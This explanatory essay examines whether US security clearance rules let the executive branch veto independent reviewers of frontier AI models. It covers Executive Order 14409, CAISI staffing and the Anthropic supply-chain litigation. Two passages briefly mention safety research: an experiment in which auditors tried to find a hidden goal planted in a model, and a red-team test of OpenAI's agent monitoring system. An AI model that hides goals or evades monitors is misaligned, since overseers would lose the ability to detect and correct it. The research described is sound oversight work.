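# Clearance Revocation as Government Leverage over Independent AI Safety Reviewers

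## What a security clearance is and how one is normally taken away

In the United States, a security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. Federal agencies grant and can withdraw clearances, and since 2018 presidents have used that power against named critics. Reviewers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, include government testers (chiefly at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), federal contractors, and private evaluators. Part of the government's testing became classified in 2026, so outside experts need the executive branch's permission to see and judge that part. Whether the executive branch can in effect veto reviewers depends on how clearances work, especially on how a person loses one.

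A university researcher who examines classified test results for an AI model at an agency's request is an independent reviewer, because she works for neither the developer nor the executive branch. For clearance purposes, however, she is an "employee". President Clinton's Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information* (1995), defines that word broadly enough to include an agency's experts and consultants and the staff of its contractors and grantees, along with civil servants and soldiers. Most of the clearance rules that apply to her come from this order.

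### Clearance, access and need to know

A reviewer cannot apply for a clearance herself. A federal agency must sponsor her for work that requires classified material (Congressional Research Service, *Security Clearance Process*, 2023). The agency requests a background investigation, and trained federal employees called adjudicators decide whether she qualifies. The three levels of clearance (confidential, secret and top secret) correspond to the damage a leak could do. Access to intelligence sources and certain especially sensitive programmes has additional, stricter rules. If the agency turns her down at this stage, the decision is a denial rather than a revocation, because she never held a clearance.

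Even if the agency finds a reviewer eligible at the top-secret level, she cannot open the test results without access, which is permission to see particular classified material. Access also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that someone who already holds the material has judged that she needs it for an authorised government task. An official can therefore keep her from seeing one set of results without changing her clearance.

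Only US citizens can hold a clearance, which limits who can serve as an outside reviewer in a field that recruits worldwide. An agency with compelling reasons may give a foreign national with special expertise limited access for a specific project. That access can cover only material that the United States could release to the person's country, and investigators must be able to adequately cover the previous ten years of the person's life. When an agency clears someone for a single classified project, as it might a researcher brought in for one round of tests, it must set at the outset a date or event on which the eligibility expires, and it must limit access to material for that project.

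### Who holds clearances, and why people keep them

The last public count for the whole government is seven years old. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), reports that 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information on 1 October 2019, and that 2,949,756 of them had access. A senior defence official gave the Senate a similar total, about 4.2 million, in March 2023.

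More recent figures cover only the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, put the eligible population at roughly 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, with 2.2 to 2.4 million in access. These figures do not update the 2019 count. The underlying data omit four of the department's intelligence agencies and include people who have left but remain eligible, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform.

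Former officials are still counted because their eligibility outlasts the job. When a person moves to work that involves no classified information, the clearance may become inactive, but the eligibility stays valid for a set period, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a guide from the research organisation RAND (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026). Under Executive Order 12968, a former government employee who left within the past two years and whose last investigation is no more than five years old can regain eligibility after a records check. If nobody renews the clearance, it eventually lapses without any finding against the person.

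Both the agency and the former official have reasons to keep the arrangement going. The agency can call on an experienced person without months of vetting. *Security Clearance as Political Weapon*, by Grey Dynamics, notes that many former senior officials rely on their clearances for contracts and consulting, so losing one can mean a direct loss of income. An outside expert is in much the same position. The next request for the expert's help may come from a different agency, and agencies must, with exceptions, accept one another's findings. They also record their decisions in shared databases, so another agency considering the expert later can normally see a revocation.

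### Who sets the standards

The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, is also the government's Security Executive Agent. Jay Clayton held the post in mid-2026. The director's main tasks as Security Executive Agent, under Executive Order 13467 as amended, are to issue uniform policies for investigations and clearance decisions and to oversee how agencies carry them out. More than 100 departments and agencies take part in the clearance process, and the director's assessment teams examine about 30 agencies or parts of agencies a year, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In individual cases at other agencies, the agency with authority over the person's clearance ordinarily makes the decision, not the director.

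Adjudicators across the government apply one standard, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. It has thirteen headings: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Each heading includes examples of conduct that raises a concern and of circumstances that lessen it. Adjudicators must weigh the whole person, including favourable facts and factors such as how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened and whether it is likely to recur.

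The heading on foreign influence is an obvious risk for an AI researcher. Foreign colleagues and business interests abroad can count against her if they create a heightened risk of pressure or divided loyalty. Criticism of an official or a policy is not one of the thirteen headings.

Walsh and colleagues say the process is neither secretive nor arbitrary, and point to the published guidelines. This seems a fair description of the written standard, but the standard leaves adjudicators a lot of room. The final decision is an "overall common sense judgment", a problem under a single heading can be enough for an unfavourable decision, and adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The burden falls on the person whose clearance is in question.

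### An ordinary revocation, step by step

Revocation is the withdrawal of a clearance that an agency has already granted. It usually begins with information about the clearance holder. The researcher may report something herself, such as a new business tie abroad, or a colleague may report her, as Executive Order 12968 encourages cleared people to do. An alert may also come from continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks that has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations. By the end of June 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations, had 27,000 open cases following up such alerts, up from 9,000 earlier in the quarter.

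While the agency investigates, it may temporarily suspend her clearance, then either reinstate or revoke it. Under the practice for defence contractors' staff that ClearanceJobs describes in *Clearance Suspension Process*, she would receive written notice with brief reasons but could not appeal, because the decision is interim. Her work on the test results would stop at once, so the practical harm would occur before the safeguards applied.

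An adjudicator then applies the guidelines. Instead of revocation, the adjudicator may recommend that she keep the clearance with a warning or with conditions that manage the risk. If the agency concludes that she no longer meets the standard, Executive Order 12968 requires it to give her a written explanation, as detailed as national security and other law permit. If she requests the documents behind the decision, the agency must provide them within 30 days, to the extent that freedom-of-information and privacy law would open them to her. She may hire a lawyer at her own expense. She may also reply in writing and ask for a review, after which the agency must tell her the result, the reasons and who made the decision.

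If the review goes against her, she can appeal in writing to a panel of at least three people. The agency head appoints them, and two must come from outside the security field. She must also have the chance, at some point in the process, to appear in person and present evidence to someone other than the investigators. The panel's decision is final unless the agency head personally decides the appeal, based on the panel's recommendation. The order does not provide for a decision-maker from outside the executive branch at any stage.

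Contractors' employees can get a fuller hearing. If a researcher works under a contract held by her university, she may come under Executive Order 10865, which President Eisenhower signed in 1960 and whose procedures the 1995 order left intact. It gives her the right to appear with a lawyer and, with exceptions for some confidential sources, to cross-examine people who have made statements against her. The rules for defence contractors are in the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). An administrative judge hears the case under the same thirteen guidelines, and either side can take the decision to an appeal board. A researcher whom the agency hired directly as a consultant would ordinarily have only the procedure in the 1995 order, which may not let her question an accuser.

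It is hard to establish how long revocations and appeals take. Apart from the 30 days for documents, the 1995 order has no timetable for the steps of a revocation, and agencies set their own deadlines for replies and appeals. For granting clearances, the background investigation alone averaged 82 days for high-risk cases, which include top-secret clearances, and 57 days for moderate-risk cases, which include secret ones, from April to June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council gives no matching figure for revocations or appeals. The ODNI report for 2019 charted how many intelligence-agency decisions ended in denial or revocation, but officials removed the percentages from the public copy.

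Even the published clearance times may be unreliable. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for the spring of 2024 and found 191 of them inaccurate or incomplete. Much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated how long clearances take.

### Ways around the procedure

The simplest way for an agency to end a reviewer's access is to decide that she no longer needs it, which does not require revoking her clearance. Executive Order 12968 requires an agency to end access when a person no longer needs it, and makes the agency's judgment of that need discretionary and "conclusive", meaning that the order allows no appeal. The agency does not have to find anything wrong with the researcher. It can decide that the review is over or that the project no longer requires her, without providing the explanation, chance to reply and appeal panel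 that come with a revocation. An outside expert's need for access rests entirely on the agency's request, so this is probably a more realistic way for her to lose access than a contested revocation.

Under the order, an agency head or principal deputy may also deny the researcher a particular step, such as receiving a document, by certifying that it would damage national security by revealing classified information. An agency head may also skip the whole procedure and terminate access under another law or executive order, after determining that the usual steps would be inconsistent with national security. Both judgments are again conclusive.

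A provision Congress passed in 1994, *50 USC 435* (now 50 USC 3161), requires the president to set minimum standards under which executive-branch employees learn why they are losing access and can respond before the decision is final. But it also preserves agency heads' power to terminate access under other law or executive orders.

The president has the most freedom to take clearances away. Executive orders set the detailed procedure, and a president can amend or replace them. The 1995 order expressly creates no right that a person can enforce against the government. A president can also direct agencies to act against particular people or groups without waiting for an adjudicator to raise a concern. In 2025, as Singh recounts in *National Security or Nothing to See?*, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at five firms. The order against one of them, Perkins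 Coie, called for suspension first and review afterwards, with no prior assessment of any individual lawyer. A person who loses a clearance can go to court, but under the Egan rule, from a 1988 Supreme Court case, judges do not second-guess the merits of a clearance decision.

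## When control of clearances amounts to a veto, and who else can exclude reviewers

An agency that ends a researcher's access stops her work on classified test results, but it has a veto over reviewers only if officials can stop a named expert from reviewing, no appeal can restore her in time, and nobody outside the officials' control can do the work in her place. If a colleague elsewhere can run the same tests and publish the results, the review goes ahead, although the officials have damaged the researcher's career.

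### The argument in five premises

The claim that clearances give the executive branch such a veto rests on five premises:

1. Only people with a clearance can see the evidence that would settle how dangerous a model is.
2. The executive can withdraw a named person's clearance at will.
3. No appeal works in time to matter for the review.
4. Nobody outside executive control can carry out the same review instead.
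5. The executive is willing to use the power against reviewers whose views it dislikes.

If people without clearances can see the decisive evidence, a reviewer who loses her clearance can keep working with the public version of the model and whatever the developer shows her. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for rigorous outside checks on AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that most third-party assessments already rely on public information and products. They consider this insufficient, and at least one experiment supports them. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe a test in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The team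 that could only question the model failed.

Weights and training data are ordinarily trade secrets rather than classified information, so a reviewer needs the developer's permission to see them, not a clearance. A reviewer needs a clearance only for material that the government has itself classified, such as the cyber-capability threshold under Executive Order 14409.

The premise that officials can withdraw access at will is the best supported of the five, because a need-to-know decision or a presidential order can bypass the ordinary revocation procedure. If officials had to prove a security concern first, a critic with a clean record would keep her access.

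With a working appeal, the government could delay a review but not block it outright. How much the delay matters depends on the decision the review is meant to inform. If the developer releases the model in the second week after a researcher loses her clearance, regaining it after eight months is of little use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. An appeal would have to be decided about that quickly, and the ordinary procedure doesn't guarantee this.

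If Congress or a university could do the same review, revoking a reviewer's clearance would not stop it. Dillingham and colleagues argue that nobody else could, because every institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch. This seems too strong, since outside groups do assess commercial models, and they themselves urge independent researchers to audit them. Their claim is much closer to true for classified testing, where any substitute would also need the executive's permission. A university team that tests the public product might also miss something that a government team found in a version without safeguards, so the two reviews would not be the same.

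If the government is unwilling to use clearances as leverage over reviewers, the other premises describe a power that nobody uses, though later officials could still use it to do harm. There is some evidence that the government is willing. In 2025 it withdrew the clearances of Chris Krebs, a former head of its cybersecurity agency, and Vinh Nguyen, an AI expert at the National Security Agency. Neither case arose from a review of a developer's model.

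Because the conclusion needs all five premises, the argument is less secure than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an independent 80% chance of being true would give all five together about a 33% chance. The premises are not independent, since the rules that let officials act freely also weaken appeals, so the right figure for that person would probably be higher.

### Stopping a person, stopping a finding and deterring both

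A veto over a reviewer differs from a veto over findings. Suppose three outside experts examine whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, and all three conclude that it could. If the agency then revokes the clearance of the one who has criticised the administration, the other two can still finish the report with the same conclusion. If the agency instead leaves all three clearances alone but keeps the report classified, the public never learns the result. Rules that protect clearances would help the expert in the first case, but they would not get the report published in the second.

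Control over findings is already a concern at CAISI, although no clearance is involved. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In November 2026, two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics feared that someone might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

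An agency that controls who can serve as a reviewer also controls the findings when few experts have the skill to reach a particular finding, or when officials choose an excluded reviewer's replacement. In the second case, the agency can replace a critic with someone more agreeable, so it doesn't need to edit the report.

Officials who want to avoid a critic will usually find it easier not to invite her than to remove her later, and a count of revocations will miss those cases. If an agency leaves a researcher off its list of outside experts for the next round of tests because of a newspaper article she wrote, she may never learn that anyone considered her. She has no clearance to lose and no decision to appeal. A researcher whom the agency drops halfway through is better placed, because her colleagues will notice and the agency normally owes her a written explanation if it revokes her clearance.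 She also knows what she saw, even if her nondisclosure agreement stops her from publishing it.

Deterrence can change a reviewer's findings without excluding her. Suppose a consultant who depends on her clearance for income sees a colleague lose his after a critical interview. She is halfway through a report of her own, and she changes "unsafe" to "needs further study". Officials have taken nothing from her and may not know who she is. If the colleague had instead lost his clearance for hiding payments from a foreign company, and everyone in the field knew it, she would have had no reason to change her report. The agency would have followed the same procedure in both cases, so the deterrent effect depends on why she believes he lost his clearance.

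Deterrence also requires less than a veto does. Officials must be able to withdraw a reviewer's access and seem willing to do it, and she must value what she would lose. The consultant has as much to fear even if there is an independent team elsewhere, and if she wins an appeal after a year, she has still lost a year's work. A tenured professor who does one classified project has less to fear than someone whose whole practice is classified. Control of clearances could therefore change what reviewers write even when it doesn't amount to a veto, for example because a good substitute exists.

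### What officials can do without touching a clearance

Clearances matter less if the executive could exclude the same people by other means. It already hires and dismisses the staff of its own testing bodies, and it decides which companies to buy from. Dillingham and colleagues add that it controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases, both of which give it leverage over developers. In the first half of 2026, officials used the powers over staff and suppliers in disputes connected with AI safety.

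#### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the conservative news site The Daily Signal, that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell writes that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Fall. By this account, the department changed its mind about a hire and did not remove a sitting director. The Associated Press says that Burns was hired and then fired. The government technology news site MeriTalk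 summarises Washington Post reporting that officials asked him to resign because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

The Post's explanation fits the timing, since the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic the month before. The department gave no competing reason in its statement. Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. In its April statement, however, the department had presented Fall as the centre's next director without describing the appointment as temporary. In November CAISI still had no permanent head.

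None of these accounts mentions a clearance, and the department could remove Burns without revoking one. The head of CAISI works for the executive branch, so Burns was not an independent reviewer, and the department used its ordinary power over its own staff. If the Post is right, the case still bears on whether officials are willing to exclude reviewers, because they turned away a qualified person over his former employer before he had produced any findings. But that power covers only government staff, so the department could not have dismissed Burns from a university or a private testing group.

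#### The designation of Anthropic

The Anthropic dispute concerns a developer, not a reviewer, but it began with a disagreement about what an AI model could safely do. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had also granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop its limits on the department's use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company's training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for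 either purpose, and he also argued the general point in public.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government limit a company's role in defence contracts, or exclude it from them, because its products might expose the department to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

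Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a challenge under the narrower 2011 defence statute went to Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco. A challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic had forfeited its trust through hostility in the press. Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage, because Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to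 national security days before the designation, and the department went on negotiating a contract with it immediately afterwards. She found unlawful retaliation for protected speech and held that the government should have given Anthropic a hearing before acting.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) details the reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law to cover the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product to deny the government its function. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off, but the majority answered that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not use one frozen version indefinitely. The majority accepted that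 Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. It also held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough, despite the lack of advance notice.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the law's definition of a supply-chain risk as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit, because the definition also lists acts such as sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function. She wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) also reports. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

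On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent probably helps Anthropic's chances.

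Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority applied different definitions of a supply-chain risk, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower one. But they drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events. The majority's view would be a problem for reviewers. If an independent testing group refused to sign a department contract that let officials block publication, the department could stop working with the group and say it objected to the refusal, not to the group's critical reports.

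The litigation was also slow compared with an AI review. Anthropic received notice of the designation on 4 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court decided the merits more than six months after the notice, even though the schedule was expedited and Anthropic could afford a large legal team.

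#### What clearances add

Control of clearances adds little to the government's power over people on its payroll, because the department can already dismiss them or, as with Burns, change its mind before they start. It adds somewhat more for contractors, though an agency can often let a contract end. It adds most for independent reviewers, whom the agency can't remove in either way. An agency cannot dismiss a university professor, and supply-chain law is poorly suited to excluding an individual's judgement because it deals with products and suppliers. If her work depends on classified results, however, the agency can end that part of it by revoking her clearance. The revocation also stays on record when she changes employer, whereas losing one job or contract need not affect the next.

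Clearance decisions are also easier to defend in court, because the Egan rule keeps judges from asking whether the evidence supports them. By contrast, Lin could examine and reject the government's reasons for designating Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit majority asked whether the evidence supported that decision, even though it deferred heavily to the Secretary. This legal advantage doesn't help officials against a reviewer who works entirely from unclassified material.

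### Developers choose their evaluators

A developer has often decided whether a researcher may see anything non-public before any official considers whether she may see classified results. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Standards for these arrangements are only beginning to form. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish. For example, a developer could offer one week before a launch, exclude the model's training process and require approval of the final text. Readers of the published summary might be unable to tell whether it softened or left out bad results.

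Reviewers also face financial pressure, because a company that pays for its own review may not rehire a reviewer whose report it dislikes. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay reviewers, along with disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Several of them work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the problem at first hand but also stand to gain from wider access.

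Judged by the five premises, a developer's veto over deep review of its own models looks more complete than the government's. The developer holds the weights and training data, a rejected evaluator generally has nobody to appeal to, and no substitute can do the same work without the developer's consent.

This supports a serious objection to the concern about clearances, which is that outside review of frontier models already depends on the reviewed company's permission. Experts whom developers distrust never see the decisive evidence, and those who are let in know that they need to be invited back. On this view, a government veto takes independence away from people who have little of it. The veto may even be the lesser problem, because officials have no product to sell. A government team with early and deep access might also learn more, even under some political pressure, than many outsiders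 could learn from the public product.

A second veto can still make a substantial difference, although the objection is right about how weak reviewers already are. If a review needs the consent of both the developer and the executive, only people acceptable to both can take part. Suppose that, of 20 qualified experts, the developer would reject eight and the executive would reject five. If the developer's eight include all of the executive's five, 12 experts remain and the executive's veto has changed nothing. If the two groups do not overlap, seven remain.

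Nobody has measured the real overlap, but there is reason to think it is far from complete. Developers worry about leaks, delays and bad publicity, whereas officials, according to the Post, objected to Burns because he had worked at a particular AI company. Many developers would count that kind of experience in his favor. The two vetoes also differ in scope. A researcher whom one developer turns away can try a competitor, but one who loses her clearance can lose access to classified work on every developer's models.

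The worst case is probably one in which the developer and the officials want the same answer, for example about a model the military already relies on. Dillingham and colleagues point out that developers compete hard for government business and have reason to anticipate what the executive wants, even when nobody asks. The two vetoes might then exclude much the same people, and those would be the people most likely to report the result that neither party wanted, even though the overlap looks harmless on the arithmetic above.

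### When a government role would strengthen reviewers

The government can also help reviewers get past a developer's veto. Brundage and colleagues want it to include auditing requirements in its purchasing, so that a developer that refused an audit would risk losing sales. They also propose standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a developer to shop for a friendly auditor, and legal protection for good-faith safety research. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the profession, modeled on the board that supervises auditors of US listed companies. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, with legal authority to test the models the government uses and a duty to report the results to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

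Whether mandatory access strengthens a reviewer depends on who can remove her. Suppose a law obliges developers to admit any accredited team, and an agency can object to an individual member only by giving reasons to someone outside the executive branch. A reviewer on that team can criticise the developer without fear of being shut out, and she has some protection from officials too. If the same law requires every member to hold a clearance, and an agency can end her access by deciding that she no longer needs it, she depends on the agency instead of the developer, though she may still see much more than she did before. The change is worthwhile if developers would have shut out more good reviewers than officials do, and if the remaining reviewers are still willing to report what they find.

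Accreditation could create the same problem even if auditors needed no clearances. The "auditor of auditors" could discipline auditors by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, so the body would itself need protection from officials who wanted a particular auditor removed.

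## How much US review of AI models now requires a clearance

Most outside review of AI models in the United States still requires no security clearance, because reviewers work with public products or with material developers show them under contract. The part that does require one grew in June 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The argument for a veto starts from the premise that only people with a clearance can see the evidence needed to determine how dangerous a model is. Whether that is true depends on the danger and on the material a reviewer needs to assess it.

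### What reviewers can learn from different material

A reviewer needs a clearance if the test, the knowledge needed to grade the answers, or the computer network the test runs on is classified. For example, people who know real weapon designs can say whether a model's detailed account of how to build a nuclear weapon would work, and much of what they know is classified. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) have both the expertise and the classified facilities. They could host classified testing, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices.

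To examine how a developer built and controls a model, reviewers usually need confidential company material, which requires the developer's permission rather than a clearance. With enough of this material, they can look for hidden goals, find out what the model does when it doesn't refuse, and check whether the company's internal controls work. In 2026, for example, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both independent AI safety organisations, tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They had three weeks of deep access, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

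A reviewer who has only the public product can show that a model is able to do something, such as write a working cyberattack, by getting the model to do it. If she fails, the model may still be able to do it. The safeguards may have held, or she may have asked badly, and someone with a different version might succeed. She can learn more from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, because she can remove its safeguards and study its internal workings without permission from the developer or an agency.

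Even hacking ability, the subject of the new classified test, can be reviewed publicly in this way. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its release. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). These include results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete attack. According to a letter to the Commerce Department from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, the institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The assessment is fairly strong evidence against the premise in its general form, because it shows that evidence about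 a serious danger can be public. The published results can't, however, show how Kimi K3 would score on the government's classified test.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up a system for examining the most capable models before release. The three were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult NIST, among others, but the order gave CAISI no role of its own. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations.

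#### The classified benchmark

The departments' first task was to develop "a classified benchmarking process", a standard set of tests for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention clearances, but anyone who works with the classified tests needs one. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

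The departments are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Officials can therefore decide whether an outside researcher receives one, and the order expressly creates no right she could enforce in court.

There is a good reason to classify at least some of this. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but acknowledges that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Developers could also inflate their models' scores by training on published questions. Preventing that requires keeping the questions private, which an agency can do without classifying them. In July, NIST announced an evaluation platform that will grade models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

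#### The NSA director's determination

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read literally, the determination covers only where to set the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* and Horizon both take it to also cover whether a particular model has passed the threshold, which is probably what the drafters meant.

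Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of this step, and quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, calling the test "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A developer can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, which would make the model hard to assess, but the NSA could test it once it was on sale. The order imposes no penalty or duty on the developer of a covered model.

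#### Up to 30 days of access

The order also told the departments to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come before the public release, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release.

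Thirty days leaves an outside expert little time to defend her clearance. If an agency moved to revoke it on the first day of testing and she asked for the documents behind the decision, the agency would have 30 days to provide them, so testing could end before she read them. A developer could delay the release for her, but the order does not require this.

#### Trusted partners

Developers and the government then jointly choose the trusted partners, which get early use of a covered model "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". An electricity company, for example, might use the model to find and repair flaws in its systems before attackers have the same tool. Elsewhere, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get better access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

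A trusted partner such as the electricity company is not a reviewer. It may learn a lot about what the model can do, but nobody has asked it to judge the developer's safety claims, and as a customer it may not want to. Government records support this reading. In a lawsuit over the framework, officials listed 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which partners could have a covered model before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials drew the names from the companies' confidential customer lists. The records describe the partners as "cleared" for access, which seems to mean approved to use the model rather than holding a security clearance.

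Control over the list therefore gives the executive a say in who uses a model early, and only incidentally in who reviews it, though a private evaluator might still want to be on the list. The order does not forbid a developer from showing a covered model to an outside evaluator during the 30 days, but the framework could. The government could then delay private review of the most capable models without revoking anyone's clearance.

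#### No mandatory licensing

The last clause of Section 3 says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. A developer can decline to take part and still release its model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system will have gaps if major developers decline.

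The clause limits only that section, but the administration has other powers. In June it put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with the government on their security, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance with the order. Developers that saw this happen might well volunteer as a precaution. If more developers take part, more of the earliest evidence about new models will go to officials first.

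### The unpublished framework

The White House said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that a White House official said the administration was talking to many more companies. On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions as saying that the White House did not intend to publish the framework.

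Later that month or soon after, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that his agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not say which companies had agreed to provide it. Defense One also reports that the White House had told developers it would leave open-weight models out of the testing programme. That exclusion limits how far classified testing can displace public review, because open-weight models are the ones outsiders can examine most deeply without permission.

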